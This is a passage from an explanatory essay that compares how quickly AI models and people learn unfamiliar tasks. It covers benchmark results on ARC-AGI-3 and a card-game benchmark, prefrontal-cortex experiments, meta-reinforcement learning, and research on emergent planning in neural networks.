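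By autumn, the best models were scoring above the median person. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page about one of the benchmark's researchers, summarizes an October report in which GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts. The model exploited a single card that let it avoid most of the fatigue and travel problems. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch considered the strategy legitimate but banned the card because it wanted to measure all-round learning, not whether a model could find one trick. Earlier models had used the card without working out how powerful it was.

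A model can still score high because it was good at the task from the start. To isolate the effect of practice, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a model's best result after eight practice games with its best result in a separate run of only two games, where it must do well immediately. In July, this difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three.

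In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games, gaining almost as much as people. The models' weights did not change during play, so these newer models must have become better at learning from notes and compressed histories.

The comparison with people is approximate. People can't be made to forget a game between attempts, so Epoch measured each person's gain as the difference between their first two attempts and their last two. People knew that their early attempts didn't count and may have explored more freely, which would exaggerate their improvement, although Epoch read records of their games and found no one who wasted the early attempts. Some had also played *Earthborne Rangers* before, which may have left them less to learn. With only 13 people,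 and biases that could raise or lower the measured improvement, "almost as much" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

### How much do these results count for?

The ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result. This makes it much easier to learn from few examples, because one test can show what a button does, whereas a learner has to repeat the test when results vary by chance. The games also have definite goals and fixed rules. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world and that Astra's score does not make it a general intelligence.

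Astra's training also matters to the comparison. Besides pretraining, it may have included practice on similar games, as the foundation believes happened with its earlier grid puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games deliberately different from the public ones and tries to rule out systems built especially for the benchmark, so Astra is unlikely to have succeeded by memorising solutions. These precautions don't show how much of the improvement between March and September came from better general learning ability and how much from practice.

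Astra was efficient in moves but expensive to run. The run that scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also estimated that the energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity, which makes Astra about 500,000 times as expensive. That ratio overstates the difference in energy, because the price of using a model also covers chips, staff and profit.

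### Does the learning last?

When people practise a game, their brains change in lasting ways, and they usually still have some of the skill the next day. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes that when AI learns from repeated attempts, it typically does so only in context. The model itself is unchanged when the session ends, and nothing it learned carries over except any notes that someone saves for it.

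In EBR-bench, Epoch runs each model several times independently, so a model that has mastered the game over ten attempts begins the next run as a beginner. This lets researchers measure the same learner from scratch as often as they like, but a model used in a job would have to be taught the same task again in each new run.

Saved notes can partly close the gap. A model could write a strategy guide for its later sessions, and newer models appear to be better at both writing and using such notes. But the model would have to reread the guide each time, and the guide would contain only what the model could put into words. People keep habits and judgements they would struggle to describe, such as a feel for when a plan is about to go wrong.

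Neither benchmark tests whether a model can return to a game after a break, or whether mastering ten games makes the eleventh easier. ARC-AGI-3 gives each player one attempt at each game, and EBR-bench uses a single game. The results so far show that the best models can learn some unfamiliar tasks within a session about as quickly as people, and sometimes more quickly, but they don't show that models can accumulate such learning over months, as an apprentice does.

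## What does the prefrontal cortex do in fast learning?

People can use working memory, which depends partly on the prefrontal cortex, to learn a game within one session, much as language models use a record of the game. Experiments also link this region to giving extra weight to a single event, switching from searching for an answer to using it, and reusing parts of familiar tasks. Most of these experiments recorded brain activity while people or monkeys learned, so they can show what happens in the region during fast learning, but not whether learning would be slower without it.

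### Working memory and slow habits

In 2012, Anne Collins and Michael Frank introduced a task that separates working memory from slower kinds of learning. The player sees one picture at a time and presses one of three buttons. Each picture has one correct button, and the feedback is always accurate. Each block repeats a set of two to six pictures. People learn almost as fast as possible when the set has two pictures, but their accuracy climbs gradually when it has six.

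A standard model-free learner would not show this difference. It keeps a value *Q* for each combination of picture and button, and after each trial it corrects that value by a fraction *α* of its prediction error:

$$Q_{\text{new}}=Q+\alpha\,(r-Q)$$

Here *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* is the learning rate. If *Q* starts at 1/3 and *α* is 0.1, one correct answer raises *Q* to 0.4, and ten correct answers raise it to about 0.77. The number of other pictures in the block does not affect these values.

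Collins and Frank therefore added a second process, working memory, with a learning rate of 1. It stores an answer completely after one trial but soon starts to lose it, and the player relies on it less when there are more pictures to remember. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* explains that the delay between two appearances of a picture also helps separate the two processes, because working memory fades during the delay and gradual learning does not. Someone who learns a short list quickly by using working memory may seem to have a high learning rate, even though their gradual learning is no faster than usual.

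Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people, focusing on their mistakes. Each picture had two wrong buttons, and someone who learns from failure should avoid the one that has failed more often. People did this when there were few pictures, but in four of the five datasets that included six-picture blocks, they did not do it in those blocks. Late in learning, people in two of the datasets tended to repeat their mistakes.

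The model that best fitted these results combined working memory with a habit process, which strengthens whatever the person did, right or wrong. On its own, the habit process would never do better than chance. But working memory leads the person to press the correct button often enough for that choice to become a habit. If this is right, working memory did all the learning from success and failure in these experiments, and the habit process made the learned choices last.

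Learning that relies on working memory may not last as well. In *Age-related differences in prefrontal glutamate are associated with increased working memory decay*, people's accuracy on a later test fell more for pictures they had learned in blocks of three than in blocks of six, probably because they had relied more on working memory in the shorter blocks and formed weaker lasting associations. The study also links age differences in glutamate, a chemical brain cells use for signalling, to faster fading of working memory, which can make older adults look like slow learners.

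The glutamate result links the behaviour to the prefrontal cortex only by correlation. Other regions probably matter too. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* reports that people whose caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, produced more dopamine were more accurate on a task of this kind. Working memory may therefore depend on a wider circuit that includes the prefrontal cortex.

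None of this requires much planning. To do well, the player only has to remember which button worked.

### Learning from a single event

People can't memorise everything that happens to them, so they need a way to pick out the events that matter. *Neural Computations Mediating One-Shot Learning in the Human Brain* (Lee, O’Doherty and Shimojo, 2015) proposed that people learn most from a single event when they are especially unsure what causes what.

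Forty-seven people took part, 20 of them in a brain scanner. In each round, they watched five sequences of five abstract pictures. One picture appeared 16 times in the round, another eight times and another once. Each sequence ended with a gain or loss of money. For the people in the scanner, four sequences ended with a gain of $10 and one with a loss of $50. At the end of the round, people rated from 0 to 10 how likely each picture was to cause the unusual outcome.

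When the rare picture appeared in the same sequence as the rare outcome, most people blamed it after that single pairing, no matter how long before the outcome it had appeared. When the rare picture came before an ordinary outcome, people were no more likely to blame it than to blame a familiar picture.

Lee and colleagues explained the ratings with a Bayesian model. For each picture, the model keeps an estimate of how likely it is to be the cause, together with the variance of that estimate, which measures how uncertain it is. The learning rate for picture *i* depends on how its variance *V* compares with that of the other pictures:

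$$\gamma_i=\frac{e^{\tau V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau V_j}}$$

The constant *τ* sets how strongly the model favours the most uncertain picture. Suppose *τ* is 100. If three pictures each have a variance of 0.02, they each get a learning rate of one third, and learning is gradual. If one picture's variance is instead 0.05, its learning rate is 0.91 and the others' are about 0.05 each. The model then learns a lot about the uncertain picture from one event and little about the others.

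The model fitted people's ratings better than a simple rule of attributing a new outcome to a new picture. Novelty and uncertainty often occur together, but about 40% of the moments when the model predicted one-shot learning involved pictures that people had already seen several times.

Brain scans showed that activity in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobes, increased with uncertainty about the cause. The hippocampus, which is important for remembering single events, became more active only when the model's learning rate was in its top tenth. Activity in the two regions was also more closely correlated at those moments. Lee and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal region switches on the hippocampus when a single event is worth remembering.

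Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation between the regions may not show cause. The hippocampus might influence the prefrontal cortex, or a third region might drive both. For the participants in the scanner, the rare outcome was always a loss. Other participants gave similar ratings when it was a gain, but the researchers did not scan them. The ratings measure how strongly people blamed a picture, not how many trials they needed to find a correct answer.

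People only watched during the learning phase, so they could draw a conclusion from one event without planning any actions. They may still have reasoned about the event, for example by thinking that the new picture must have caused the loss.

### From searching to using

Monkeys can also learn from one reward if they already understand the problem. In *A One-Shot Shift from Explore to Exploit in Monkey Prefrontal Cortex*, Achterberg, Kadohisa and colleagues (2022) recorded the activity of brain cells in two monkeys during such a task. In its simpler version, a monkey saw four objects, one of which would bring a reward. The monkey touched them one at a time until it found the right one, and could then earn three more rewards by choosing it again.

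A perfect player never tries the same wrong object twice, so it finds the reward in one, two, three or four touches, all equally likely, for an average of 2.5. It then needs one touch for each further reward. The monkeys came close to this.

The researchers recorded 254 cells in the lateral (outer) prefrontal cortex. When the objects appeared, about 17% of the cells fired at different rates depending on whether the monkey was still searching or already knew the answer, and about 20% did so when the monkey got feedback. Some cells were more active during the search and others afterwards. Their activity changed after the first reward, then stayed the same as the monkey collected the other three. When the monkey made a mistake just after its first success, the cells that were more active during the search partly kept their earlier pattern, which suggests that the monkey had not fully learned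 the answer.

As the monkey rules out wrong objects, the chance that the next one is right rises from a quarter to a third, then to a half, and finally to certainty. These cells' average activity did not follow this gradual rise, so they were not simply tracking how likely a reward was.

Before the recordings, the monkeys practised the final version of the task for months, always with the same two sets of four objects. In each problem, they only had to learn which familiar object currently brought the reward. Achterberg and colleagues point out that such rapid learning relies on very specific prior knowledge, and suggest that less familiar tasks may involve more gradual brain signals.

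The switch in the cells could help the monkey change its behavior, or it could just reflect what the monkey has learned. It may not be specific to the prefrontal cortex. The effect looked weaker in 170 cells from the parietal cortex, further back in the brain, but a direct comparison found no reliable difference between the regions. This kind of one-shot learning can't by itself explain why people learn faster than monkeys, since monkeys do it too.

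### New tasks from familiar parts

Someone who meets a new task may still know some of its parts. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, tested whether the brain reuses such parts by training two macaques on three overlapping tasks:

- In the shape task, the monkey judged whether a coloured blob looked more like a bunny or a letter T, and answered by looking to the upper left or lower right.
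- In one colour task, it judged whether the blob was red or green and looked in the same two directions.
- In the other colour task, it made the same judgement but looked to the upper right or lower left.

The researchers recorded 480 cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex and about 600 in four other regions. They trained a program, called a classifier, to tell from the prefrontal activity whether the monkey was looking at a red or green blob. A classifier trained on one colour task also worked on the other, although the monkeys moved their eyes in different directions in the two tasks. The brain therefore seems to have used a common pattern of activity for colour in both. In the other regions, the colour patterns carried over between tasks less well, or not at all. The patterns for eye movements carried over in every region.

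Timothy Buschman, who led the research group, calls these shared patterns "cognitive Legos" in a SciTechDaily article, which suggests they could explain why people learn new tasks so quickly. The experiment did not test that. The monkeys had practised all three tasks for months, and after each change of task they only had to work out which one they were doing. Even this could be slow. In the shape task, they were right 47% of the time around the 15th trial and 71% around the 75th.

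But when tasks share patterns, what an animal learns in one task can interfere with another. The monkeys' brains seemed to reduce this interference by weakening the signals for whichever feature was irrelevant. Tafazoli and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether the shared patterns help animals learn new tasks.

People can combine familiar parts into a new task by following instructions, without any practice. Michael Cole and other psychologists study this ability, which they call rapid instructed task learning. They build many tasks from a small set of rules, kinds of judgement and responses. One instruction might be "if both words name something sweet, press the left button". Someone who has practised each part in other combinations can often follow a new instruction correctly on the first trial.

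The review *Cognitive Control* describes brain scans of people following instructions for tasks that combined parts in familiar or new ways. Classifiers trained to recognise the parts from lateral prefrontal activity worked on both kinds of combination, and stronger activity patterns were associated with better performance. The pattern for each part therefore seems to be similar in new and familiar tasks, although the scans don't establish that these patterns enable people to follow the instructions.

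If monkeys and people both have reusable parts, people may learn faster partly because language lets others tell them how to combine those parts. They still need executive function to hold the instruction in mind and resist old habits. But following a simple instruction doesn't require looking ahead, because they have already been told what to do.

### Testing a new strategy

Without instructions, a learner has to notice that its current approach no longer works and then find a better one. Koechlin (2014) argues in *An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making* that the prefrontal cortex evolved mainly to solve this problem. Gradual reinforcement learning alone works poorly in a changing world, because learning a new strategy erases the old one. If the old situation returns, the animal has to relearn the old strategy.

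In Koechlin's theory, the brain estimates the reliability *λ* of its current strategy, which is the probability that the present situation is the one in which it learned that strategy. It updates this estimate after each outcome using Bayes's rule. In simplified notation:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\frac{\lambda\,p}{\lambda\,p+(1-\lambda)\,q}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the outcome if the strategy fits the situation, and *q* is its probability if the situation is unfamiliar. Koechlin estimates *q* by treating all outcomes as equally likely. The brain keeps the strategy as long as *λ* is above one half.

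Suppose a strategy succeeds 90% of the time when it applies and 50% of the time when it doesn't, and the player starts out 90% sure that it applies (*λ* = 0.9). After one failure, *λ* falls to 0.64, so the player carries on. After a second, it falls to 0.26 and the player gives up the strategy. A gradual learner with a learning rate of 0.1 would still value the same action at 0.73 after both failures, down from 0.9.

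The brain then creates a new strategy by mixing old ones from long-term memory, giving more weight to those that fit the current evidence. It tries out the new strategy and stores it if it proves reliable. If an older strategy proves reliable first, the brain returns to that and discards the new one. Koechlin calls this hypothesis testing. It should reduce the experience needed to learn, because the learner can bring back an old strategy without relearning it, and even a new strategy starts from relevant knowledge.

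Koechlin suggests that these abilities evolved in stages. The prefrontal regions that rodents have can judge a strategy only by its results. In primates, lateral regions also use cues from the surroundings, so the animal can switch strategies before it makes a mistake. In people, the lateral frontal pole, at the front of the brain, also keeps track of two or three other strategies while the person follows the current one. This would let someone switch straight to a better strategy instead of only noticing that the current one has failed.

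Koechlin cites earlier work with Anne Collins in which a model that tracked two or three alternatives best accounted for people's choices in changing situations. Brain scans show activity in the frontal pole when people keep one task in mind while doing another. Miyamoto, Rushworth and Shea (2023) link the lateral frontal pole to keeping track of alternative goals and deciding whether to switch to them.

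The theory offers a specific reason why people might learn faster than monkeys, which the recordings from monkeys cannot do. But the difference between the species may be less sharp than Koechlin proposes. While Tafazoli and colleagues' monkeys were doing the colour task with its own response directions, a classifier could identify from their prefrontal activity which of the other two tasks they had done before it, with 62% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. The monkeys also did better at the other colour task if they had been doing that task, rather than the shape task, before the interruption. They therefore kept some trace of a strategy they were not using, although this doesn't mean they were judging how reliable it was.

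In this theory, the brain mostly compares strategies by how well they have predicted recent events, not by imagining future ones. The process comes closest to planning when the brain creates a new strategy. Koechlin thinks the brain then adjusts that strategy before trying it, using its predictions of what each action will lead to and how valuable those results are now. This is a form of model-based learning.

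### What happens when researchers disrupt the region?

Researchers can test whether a brain region is necessary for an ability by disrupting it and seeing what changes. Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues did this in a 2026 study of planning in macaques and people, *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*. They were interested in metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking or performance, and especially in whether monkeys can predict how well they will perform.

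On each trial, the player chose between two clouds of moving dots and then said which way most of the dots in the chosen cloud were moving. One cloud always brought a reward for a correct answer, but its direction could be hard to see. The other cloud's direction was easy to see, but a correct answer brought a reward only some of the time, and more often when the cloud had more dots. To choose well, the player had to compare the odds of a reward from the easy cloud with the chance of getting the hard one right.

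Four macaques and 23 people did the task. The monkeys could predict their own performance to some extent. When they turned down good odds on the other option to attempt a hard cloud, they did better on it than when they turned down poor odds, as if they chose it when they felt confident. But they gave less weight to their own likely performance than to the other option's odds, while people weighted the two about equally.

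Brain scans of the monkeys linked these judgements to two separate prefrontal areas. Activity in area 45a followed the monkey's chance of answering correctly, and activity in area 47/12o followed the odds set by the task. In people, a single region in the front part of the lateral prefrontal cortex reflected both. Its connections to other regions involved in the task resembled those of the two monkey areas combined. The human region may therefore have developed from something monkeys already have. It is close to the frontal pole but distinct from it, so the result does not directly test Koechlin's theory.

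The researchers then used focused ultrasound to disrupt each area temporarily in three monkeys. For comparison, they ran sessions with no real stimulation and others with stimulation of an area unrelated to the task. Disrupting area 45a made the monkeys avoid the hard cloud even when it was the better choice. Disrupting area 47/12o made them pay less attention to the odds. Neither disruption made them worse at seeing which way the dots moved. Magnetic stimulation of the corresponding human region also made people's choices between the clouds worse.

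This is good evidence that these areas help monkeys and people predict how a choice will turn out, which is part of planning. But the monkeys already knew the task, and Miyamoto and colleagues did not measure how quickly the monkeys learned anything new. Predicting one's own success might speed up learning, for example by helping a learner decide what to practise, but testing that would need a separate experiment.

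Evidence from brain damage bears more directly on learning speed. When people with frontal-lobe damage keep following an old rule in a card-sorting task, each extra trial delays learning the new one. This supports a causal role for the frontal lobes in giving up old rules. It is weaker evidence about how people first discover a rule, and natural injuries often affect several regions and abilities at once.

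None of the recording studies disrupted the prefrontal cortex and counted how many more trials the learner needed. Collins and Frank's task would suit such an experiment. If the region mainly supports working memory, disrupting it should slow learning most in blocks of two or three pictures, which people normally learn almost at once. If Collins is also right that habits form around the answers working memory supplies, the disruption should leave people with worse habits, because they would repeat more of their mistakes.

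## Can a network learn to learn quickly without an explicit planner?

The prefrontal cortex could speed up learning without planning. According to the main rival to the planning account, slow training on many related tasks can produce a network that learns each new task quickly through its ongoing activity, without a built-in planner or even a built-in method for learning fast.

The best-known application of this idea to the brain is the meta-reinforcement-learning model of Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018). DeepMind's summary for general readers, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, presents the model as a possible reason people can grasp the basics of an unfamiliar video game in minutes.

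The model offers an explanation for why the brain seems to have two systems for learning from reward. On the standard view, the brain chemical dopamine signals a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, and this signal slowly adjusts the connections between brain cells. But prefrontal cells also encode recent choices, recent rewards and the current value of each option, which is enough information to improve choices from trial to trial. Wang and colleagues proposed that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal one.

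### How one learner trains another

The model treats the prefrontal cortex, together with deeper structures connected to it, as a recurrent network. In such a network, activity feeds back into itself, so earlier events can affect later responses. In simplified notation, the activity *h* at step *t* is:

$$h_t=f_\theta(h_{t-1},\,x_t,\,a_{t-1},\,r_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the network's current input from its surroundings, *a* and *r* are its previous action and reward, and *θ* are its weights. The network uses this activity to produce its next action and an estimate, *V*, of future reward.

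The outer loop changes the weights. At each step, dopamine signals the prediction error:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

The constant *γ* is below 1, so distant rewards count for less. When things go better than expected, *δ* is positive, and training adjusts the weights to make the latest action more likely in similar situations. This is ordinary model-free learning. Each adjustment is tiny, and the effects build up over thousands of tasks.

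The inner loop changes only the network's activity, *h*. A reward or a missed reward alters *h*, which leads to a different choice on the next trial. To check that this loop can learn by itself, the researchers froze the weights after training and gave the network new problems. In one, it chose repeatedly between two options with unknown chances of a reward. The network tried both and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for such problems. When a good option had always come with a bad one during training, the network found the good one faster, because a loss on one option was also evidence that the other was good.

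The two loops can learn at very different speeds. In one task, payoffs were stable at some times and changed often at others. The outer loop's learning rate was 0.00005. The researchers froze the network's weights and inferred a learning rate from its choices. This rate was orders of magnitude higher, and it rose when payoffs changed often, as people's learning rates do.

### Harlow's task, trial by trial

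Wang and colleagues also simulated the two-object task in which Harlow's monkeys learned to solve new problems after one trial. The network received the image on a simulated computer screen and could turn its view left or right. It first had to keep a cross in the centre of its view. Two photographs then appeared, and turning to one earned 1 point while turning to the other lost 1 point. The same pair appeared six times, with the sides shuffled, before a new pair replaced it.

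A trained network with frozen weights handles a new pair as follows:

1. On the first trial, it has no information about the photographs, so it is right half the time. Suppose it picks a boat over a teapot and loses a point.
2. The choice and the penalty feed into the network and change its activity, which now carries the information that the teapot is the winner.
3. On the second trial, the teapot may be on the other side. The network turns to it anyway.
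4. It keeps choosing the teapot until the sixth trial. The researchers then reset its activity, and it starts again with two new photographs.

The network had never seen any of the test photographs, so it could not have stored the answers in its weights. The researchers also trained it on a version of the task in which the losing photograph was new on every trial. It did just as well, although it could no longer succeed by avoiding a photograph that had lost before.

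The network can do all this without looking ahead, because it only has to retain one outcome and respond to it in a way it learned during training.

### Model-based behaviour from model-free training

Psychologists use another task, the two-step task, to detect model-based learning. The player goes left or right. Going left leads to room A 80% of the time and to room B otherwise, and going right does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and occasionally they swap. Suppose the player goes left, ends up in room B, and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to go left again. A model-based learner infers that B is probably the good room and goes right. If the player had no idea beforehand which room was better, B is now 90% likely to be the good one. Going right would then give a reward 69% of the time and going left only 31%, ignoring the small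 chance of a swap.

After model-free training on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, the frozen network behaved like the model-based learner. Rats and people usually show signs of model-based learning on this task too. Such behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a brain has a separate system for planning. It also doesn't prove that the network was looking ahead, because training might have taught it one habit for when A seems better and another for when B does.

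### Does the brain work this way?

The simulations show that the arrangement could work, but not that the brain uses it. NeuWrite West's *How the brain learns to learn* suggests disrupting the dopamine signals that reach the prefrontal cortex and seeing whether animals still improve from one set of Harlow problems to the next. The result might be hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues think dopamine may also carry information about recent rewards to the inner loop, in which case disrupting it could impair both loops.

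*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* separated the loops more cleanly, in mice. The mice practised a task in which the better option changed from time to time, and over many sessions they became better at learning from each trial. This improvement required a particular type of lasting synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex, a lower part of the prefrontal region. Expert mice could still learn from trial to trial without that change, but they did worse when the researchers inactivated the region itself. The model predicts this pattern if changing connections in the region train the inner loop and activity there runs it. The study provides causal evidence, which most of the recording studies of fast learning lack, but only from mice learning one simple task.

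Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) recorded prefrontal activity in rats that were learning how food sources ran out and refilled (*Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*). As the rats learned the rule, the patterns of activity gradually changed and came to reflect predictions about what would happen next. This fits the theory, but predicting what comes next is also part of planning.

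### Working memory and synaptic change

Today's language models also learn in two ways, in their weights and in context. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, compare in-context learning to human working memory and in-weight learning to lasting changes in synapses. Errors drive changes in the network's weights, so when in-context learning succeeds and the network makes few errors, the weights hardly change.

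The researchers tested this idea against a known result about the order of examples. People learn better from seeing all the examples of one category before those of the other when a simple rule separates the two, such as short lines and long lines, but they learn better from a random mixture when the boundary depends on a combination of length and angle that is hard to put into words.

A network that could learn only by changing its weights always did better when examples of the two categories were mixed. When the examples came in blocks, learning the second category overwrote what the network had learned about the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The researchers trained another network on 12,000 related tasks until it could learn in context, and this network reproduced both human patterns. It could learn a new simple rule from 32 examples without changing its weights, and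 did so better when the examples came in blocks. In-context learning worked poorly on the harder categories, so the network learned those by changing its weights and did better with mixed examples.

A second experiment tested whether networks could combine familiar parts. Each of 25 coloured animals had a place on a five-by-five grid, with the colour determining the column and the animal the row, or the reverse. The learner studied the nine animals in one full row and one full column. In principle, these are enough to place the other 16, because together they show which row or column goes with each colour and each kind of animal. Among people who studied the row and column one after the other, 47 of 58 could place the other 16, compared with 36 of 60 who studied the nine in random order.

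The network that learned only through its weights memorised the nine places and failed on the rest. The network that had practised learning from context was almost perfect on new versions, and it again did better with blocks. That advantage is weaker evidence than it seems, because every practice task had used blocks and the researchers found that this caused the network's preference for them. The language models GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are a more independent test, because nobody had arranged their training text for this purpose. They also generalised well and did better with blocks.

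The third experiment tested retention. The researchers randomly cut off the network's access to some of the examples, as if its working memory were overloaded. The network learned more slowly and made more errors, but its weights changed more, and when later tested without access to the examples, it had retained more of what it had learned. People show the same trade-off in the picture-and-button task.

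These results support the view that working memory, or something like it, makes fast learning possible. They do not suggest a special role for planning, because the learner never has to consider the consequences of its actions. They also provide little evidence about the prefrontal cortex, since the networks had no separate part corresponding to it. Russin and colleagues speculate that in-context learning in people may be concentrated in the prefrontal cortex because the region tends to hold information until something updates it.

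### Incentives and practice

Critics have long said that neural networks can't learn from a few examples, combine familiar parts in new ways, learn one task after another without forgetting, or reason in several steps. Irie and Lake think conventional training is largely to blame, because it neither rewards these abilities nor gives networks a chance to practise them.

Forgetting is the clearest example of the problem. Developers usually train a network on one task and then on another, scoring it only on the second task while it learns that task, so forgetting the first doesn't lower its score. The remedy is to train the network on many short sequences of tasks and test it on all the tasks at the end of each sequence. In a study by Irie and colleagues, a network trained this way learned a standard series of digit-recognition tasks without catastrophic forgetting, which hand-designed methods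 had failed to do.

Networks can learn to learn from few examples by practising on many small problems, as the networks that learned to recognise unfamiliar letters did. Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues used this approach in 2001 to train a network that learned new mathematical functions from fewer examples than conventional training needs. Adam Santoro and colleagues applied it to images in 2016. Networks trained this way often outperform hand-designed learning methods on Omniglot and on Mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs.

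Language models may get similar practice from ordinary text. An article might introduce an unfamiliar term and use it again two paragraphs later, so a model that learns the term from its first appearance will predict the later words better.

This argument weakens the claim that fast learning requires a special mechanism such as a planner. But the networks learn quickly mainly on problems that resemble the ones they were trained on, and someone usually has to design that training. People can also use what they know about their goal. For example, they may study a task differently if an experimenter tells them it will come up again in a later test. A standard network has no comparable information about future tasks unless its training or input supplies it.

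### Planning that nobody built in

A network without a built-in planner may still develop one. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Thinking ahead helps because careless moves can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The program learned by a model-free method from 250 million moves. The researchers would count it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences and used them to choose its actions.

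The researchers first trained simple classifiers to read the program's activity. For each square, the classifiers could predict fairly well whether the program would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. Some routes changed when they turned out to be blocked, which suggests that the program was evaluating them. When the researchers made the program wait five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate.

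The researchers then altered the activity to represent a longer route than the program normally takes. It followed the longer route in 90% to 99% of tests involving its own path, depending on which layer they altered, and in 56% to 81% of tests involving the path of a box. Random changes of similar size were much less effective. This is strong evidence that the program was planning.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that being able to read a future word from a language model's activity doesn't prove that the model is planning. The later numbers of a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 are predictable too, but counting takes no planning. They look for a representation that causes a later word and also shapes the words leading up to it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" if it is going to say "accountant".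 In Qwen-3 models, switching off the features that represented "accountant" made "an" less likely. Only the largest model they examined in this way, with 14 billion parameters, was consistently good at such sentences. In rhyming couplets, the larger models often prepared the rhyme in advance but did little to make the rest of the line lead up to it. Earlier research had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did plan lines to lead up to their rhymes.

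Failing to find a plan in a network is weaker evidence than finding one. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports attempts to change the rhymes chosen by Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Six standard methods failed completely, although one of them could change the model's answer to a factual question from "Paris" to "Berlin". A seventh method, which separates the model's activity into many specialised features, revealed a planning circuit.

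*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) describes a small transformer that practised on many simulated mazes. In a new five-by-five grid, it performed close to its best after its record of earlier exploration had included the reward just once. When that record contained only a roundabout route, it still found a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices. It worked out useful intermediate results while processing its memories and retrieved them when it had to choose. Fang and Rajan concluded that it used neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. Some of the planning may also have happened before the test, because the training had supplied the best move in each practice maze.

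These cases make the two accounts harder to separate, because slow training can itself produce planning. A network can also learn to control a planner that researchers supply, as in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) and *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026).

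To test whether hidden planning causes fast learning, researchers could find the plans inside a network like Fang and Rajan's, disable them without damaging its memory, and count how many more trials it needs to learn an unfamiliar task. Bush and colleagues changed a program's plans in a game it already knew, so they didn't test how planning affects the speed of learning.

### How much practice does it take?

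Wang and colleagues' model needed far more practice than the monkeys it imitates. Of 50 networks trained on the Harlow task, only 14 reached top performance, after about 100,000 pairs of photographs for each of 32 copies running in parallel. The networks spent part of this time learning to interpret the screen and keep facing it, which monkeys don't have to learn from scratch. But even after a successful network began to do better than chance, it typically needed another 4,875 pairs to master the task, while Harlow's monkeys needed about 300. That is about 16 times as many, or about 500 times as many if the 4,875 pairs, like the 100,000, are counted per copy.

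Evolution and childhood could provide much of the slow training that the theory requires. But Irie and Lake knew of no successful model trained on the kinds and amounts of experience that children get. Until someone builds one, meta-learning explains how a learner can be fast after a lot of practice, but not how people become fast learners with so little.

The theory also doesn't by itself explain why people learn faster than monkeys, which also have a prefrontal cortex and dopamine. The macaques in the card-sorting study had practised the task far more than the people but were slower to learn each new rule. People might have had more varied practice earlier in life, a larger network to train, or an outer loop that learns more from each task, but the theory gives no reason to prefer any of these explanations.

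## Does explicit planning reduce the experience needed?

Consider a game in which the player must fetch a key and take it to a door. There are four possible moves, and the shortest solution takes ten steps. The number of possible ten-step sequences is:

$$4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$$

If only one in about a million ten-move sequences works, a player who moves at random will need about a million attempts on average, or ten million moves. A player who learns how the game works needs far fewer. By touching each kind of object once or twice, the player learns that walls block the way, spiders kill, the key can be picked up and the door needs the key. The player can then plan a route without making a move.

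Planning does not require imagining a million sequences of moves. On a ten-by-ten board, the player can be in at most 100 places, with or without the key, which makes at most 200 situations. A search that never examines the same situation twice has to consider at most 800 moves.

Rewarding an intermediate step can also avoid most of those attempts. Suppose the key is five steps away and picking it up earns a point. A random player would find it after about 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, attempts. Once the player had learned to repeat those five steps, finding the door would take about 1,024 more. The reward cuts the number of attempts by a factor of about 500. Planning also can't replace the first contact with an object, because a player can't learn what an unfamiliar orange square does just by thinking about it.

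### A program that learns the rules

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent) to play in much this way. It learns three kinds of rule:

- how each kind of object behaves by itself, for example whether it stays still, moves at random or chases something
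- what happens when two kinds of object touch, such as one pushing, destroying or picking up the other, and whether this depends on what the player is carrying
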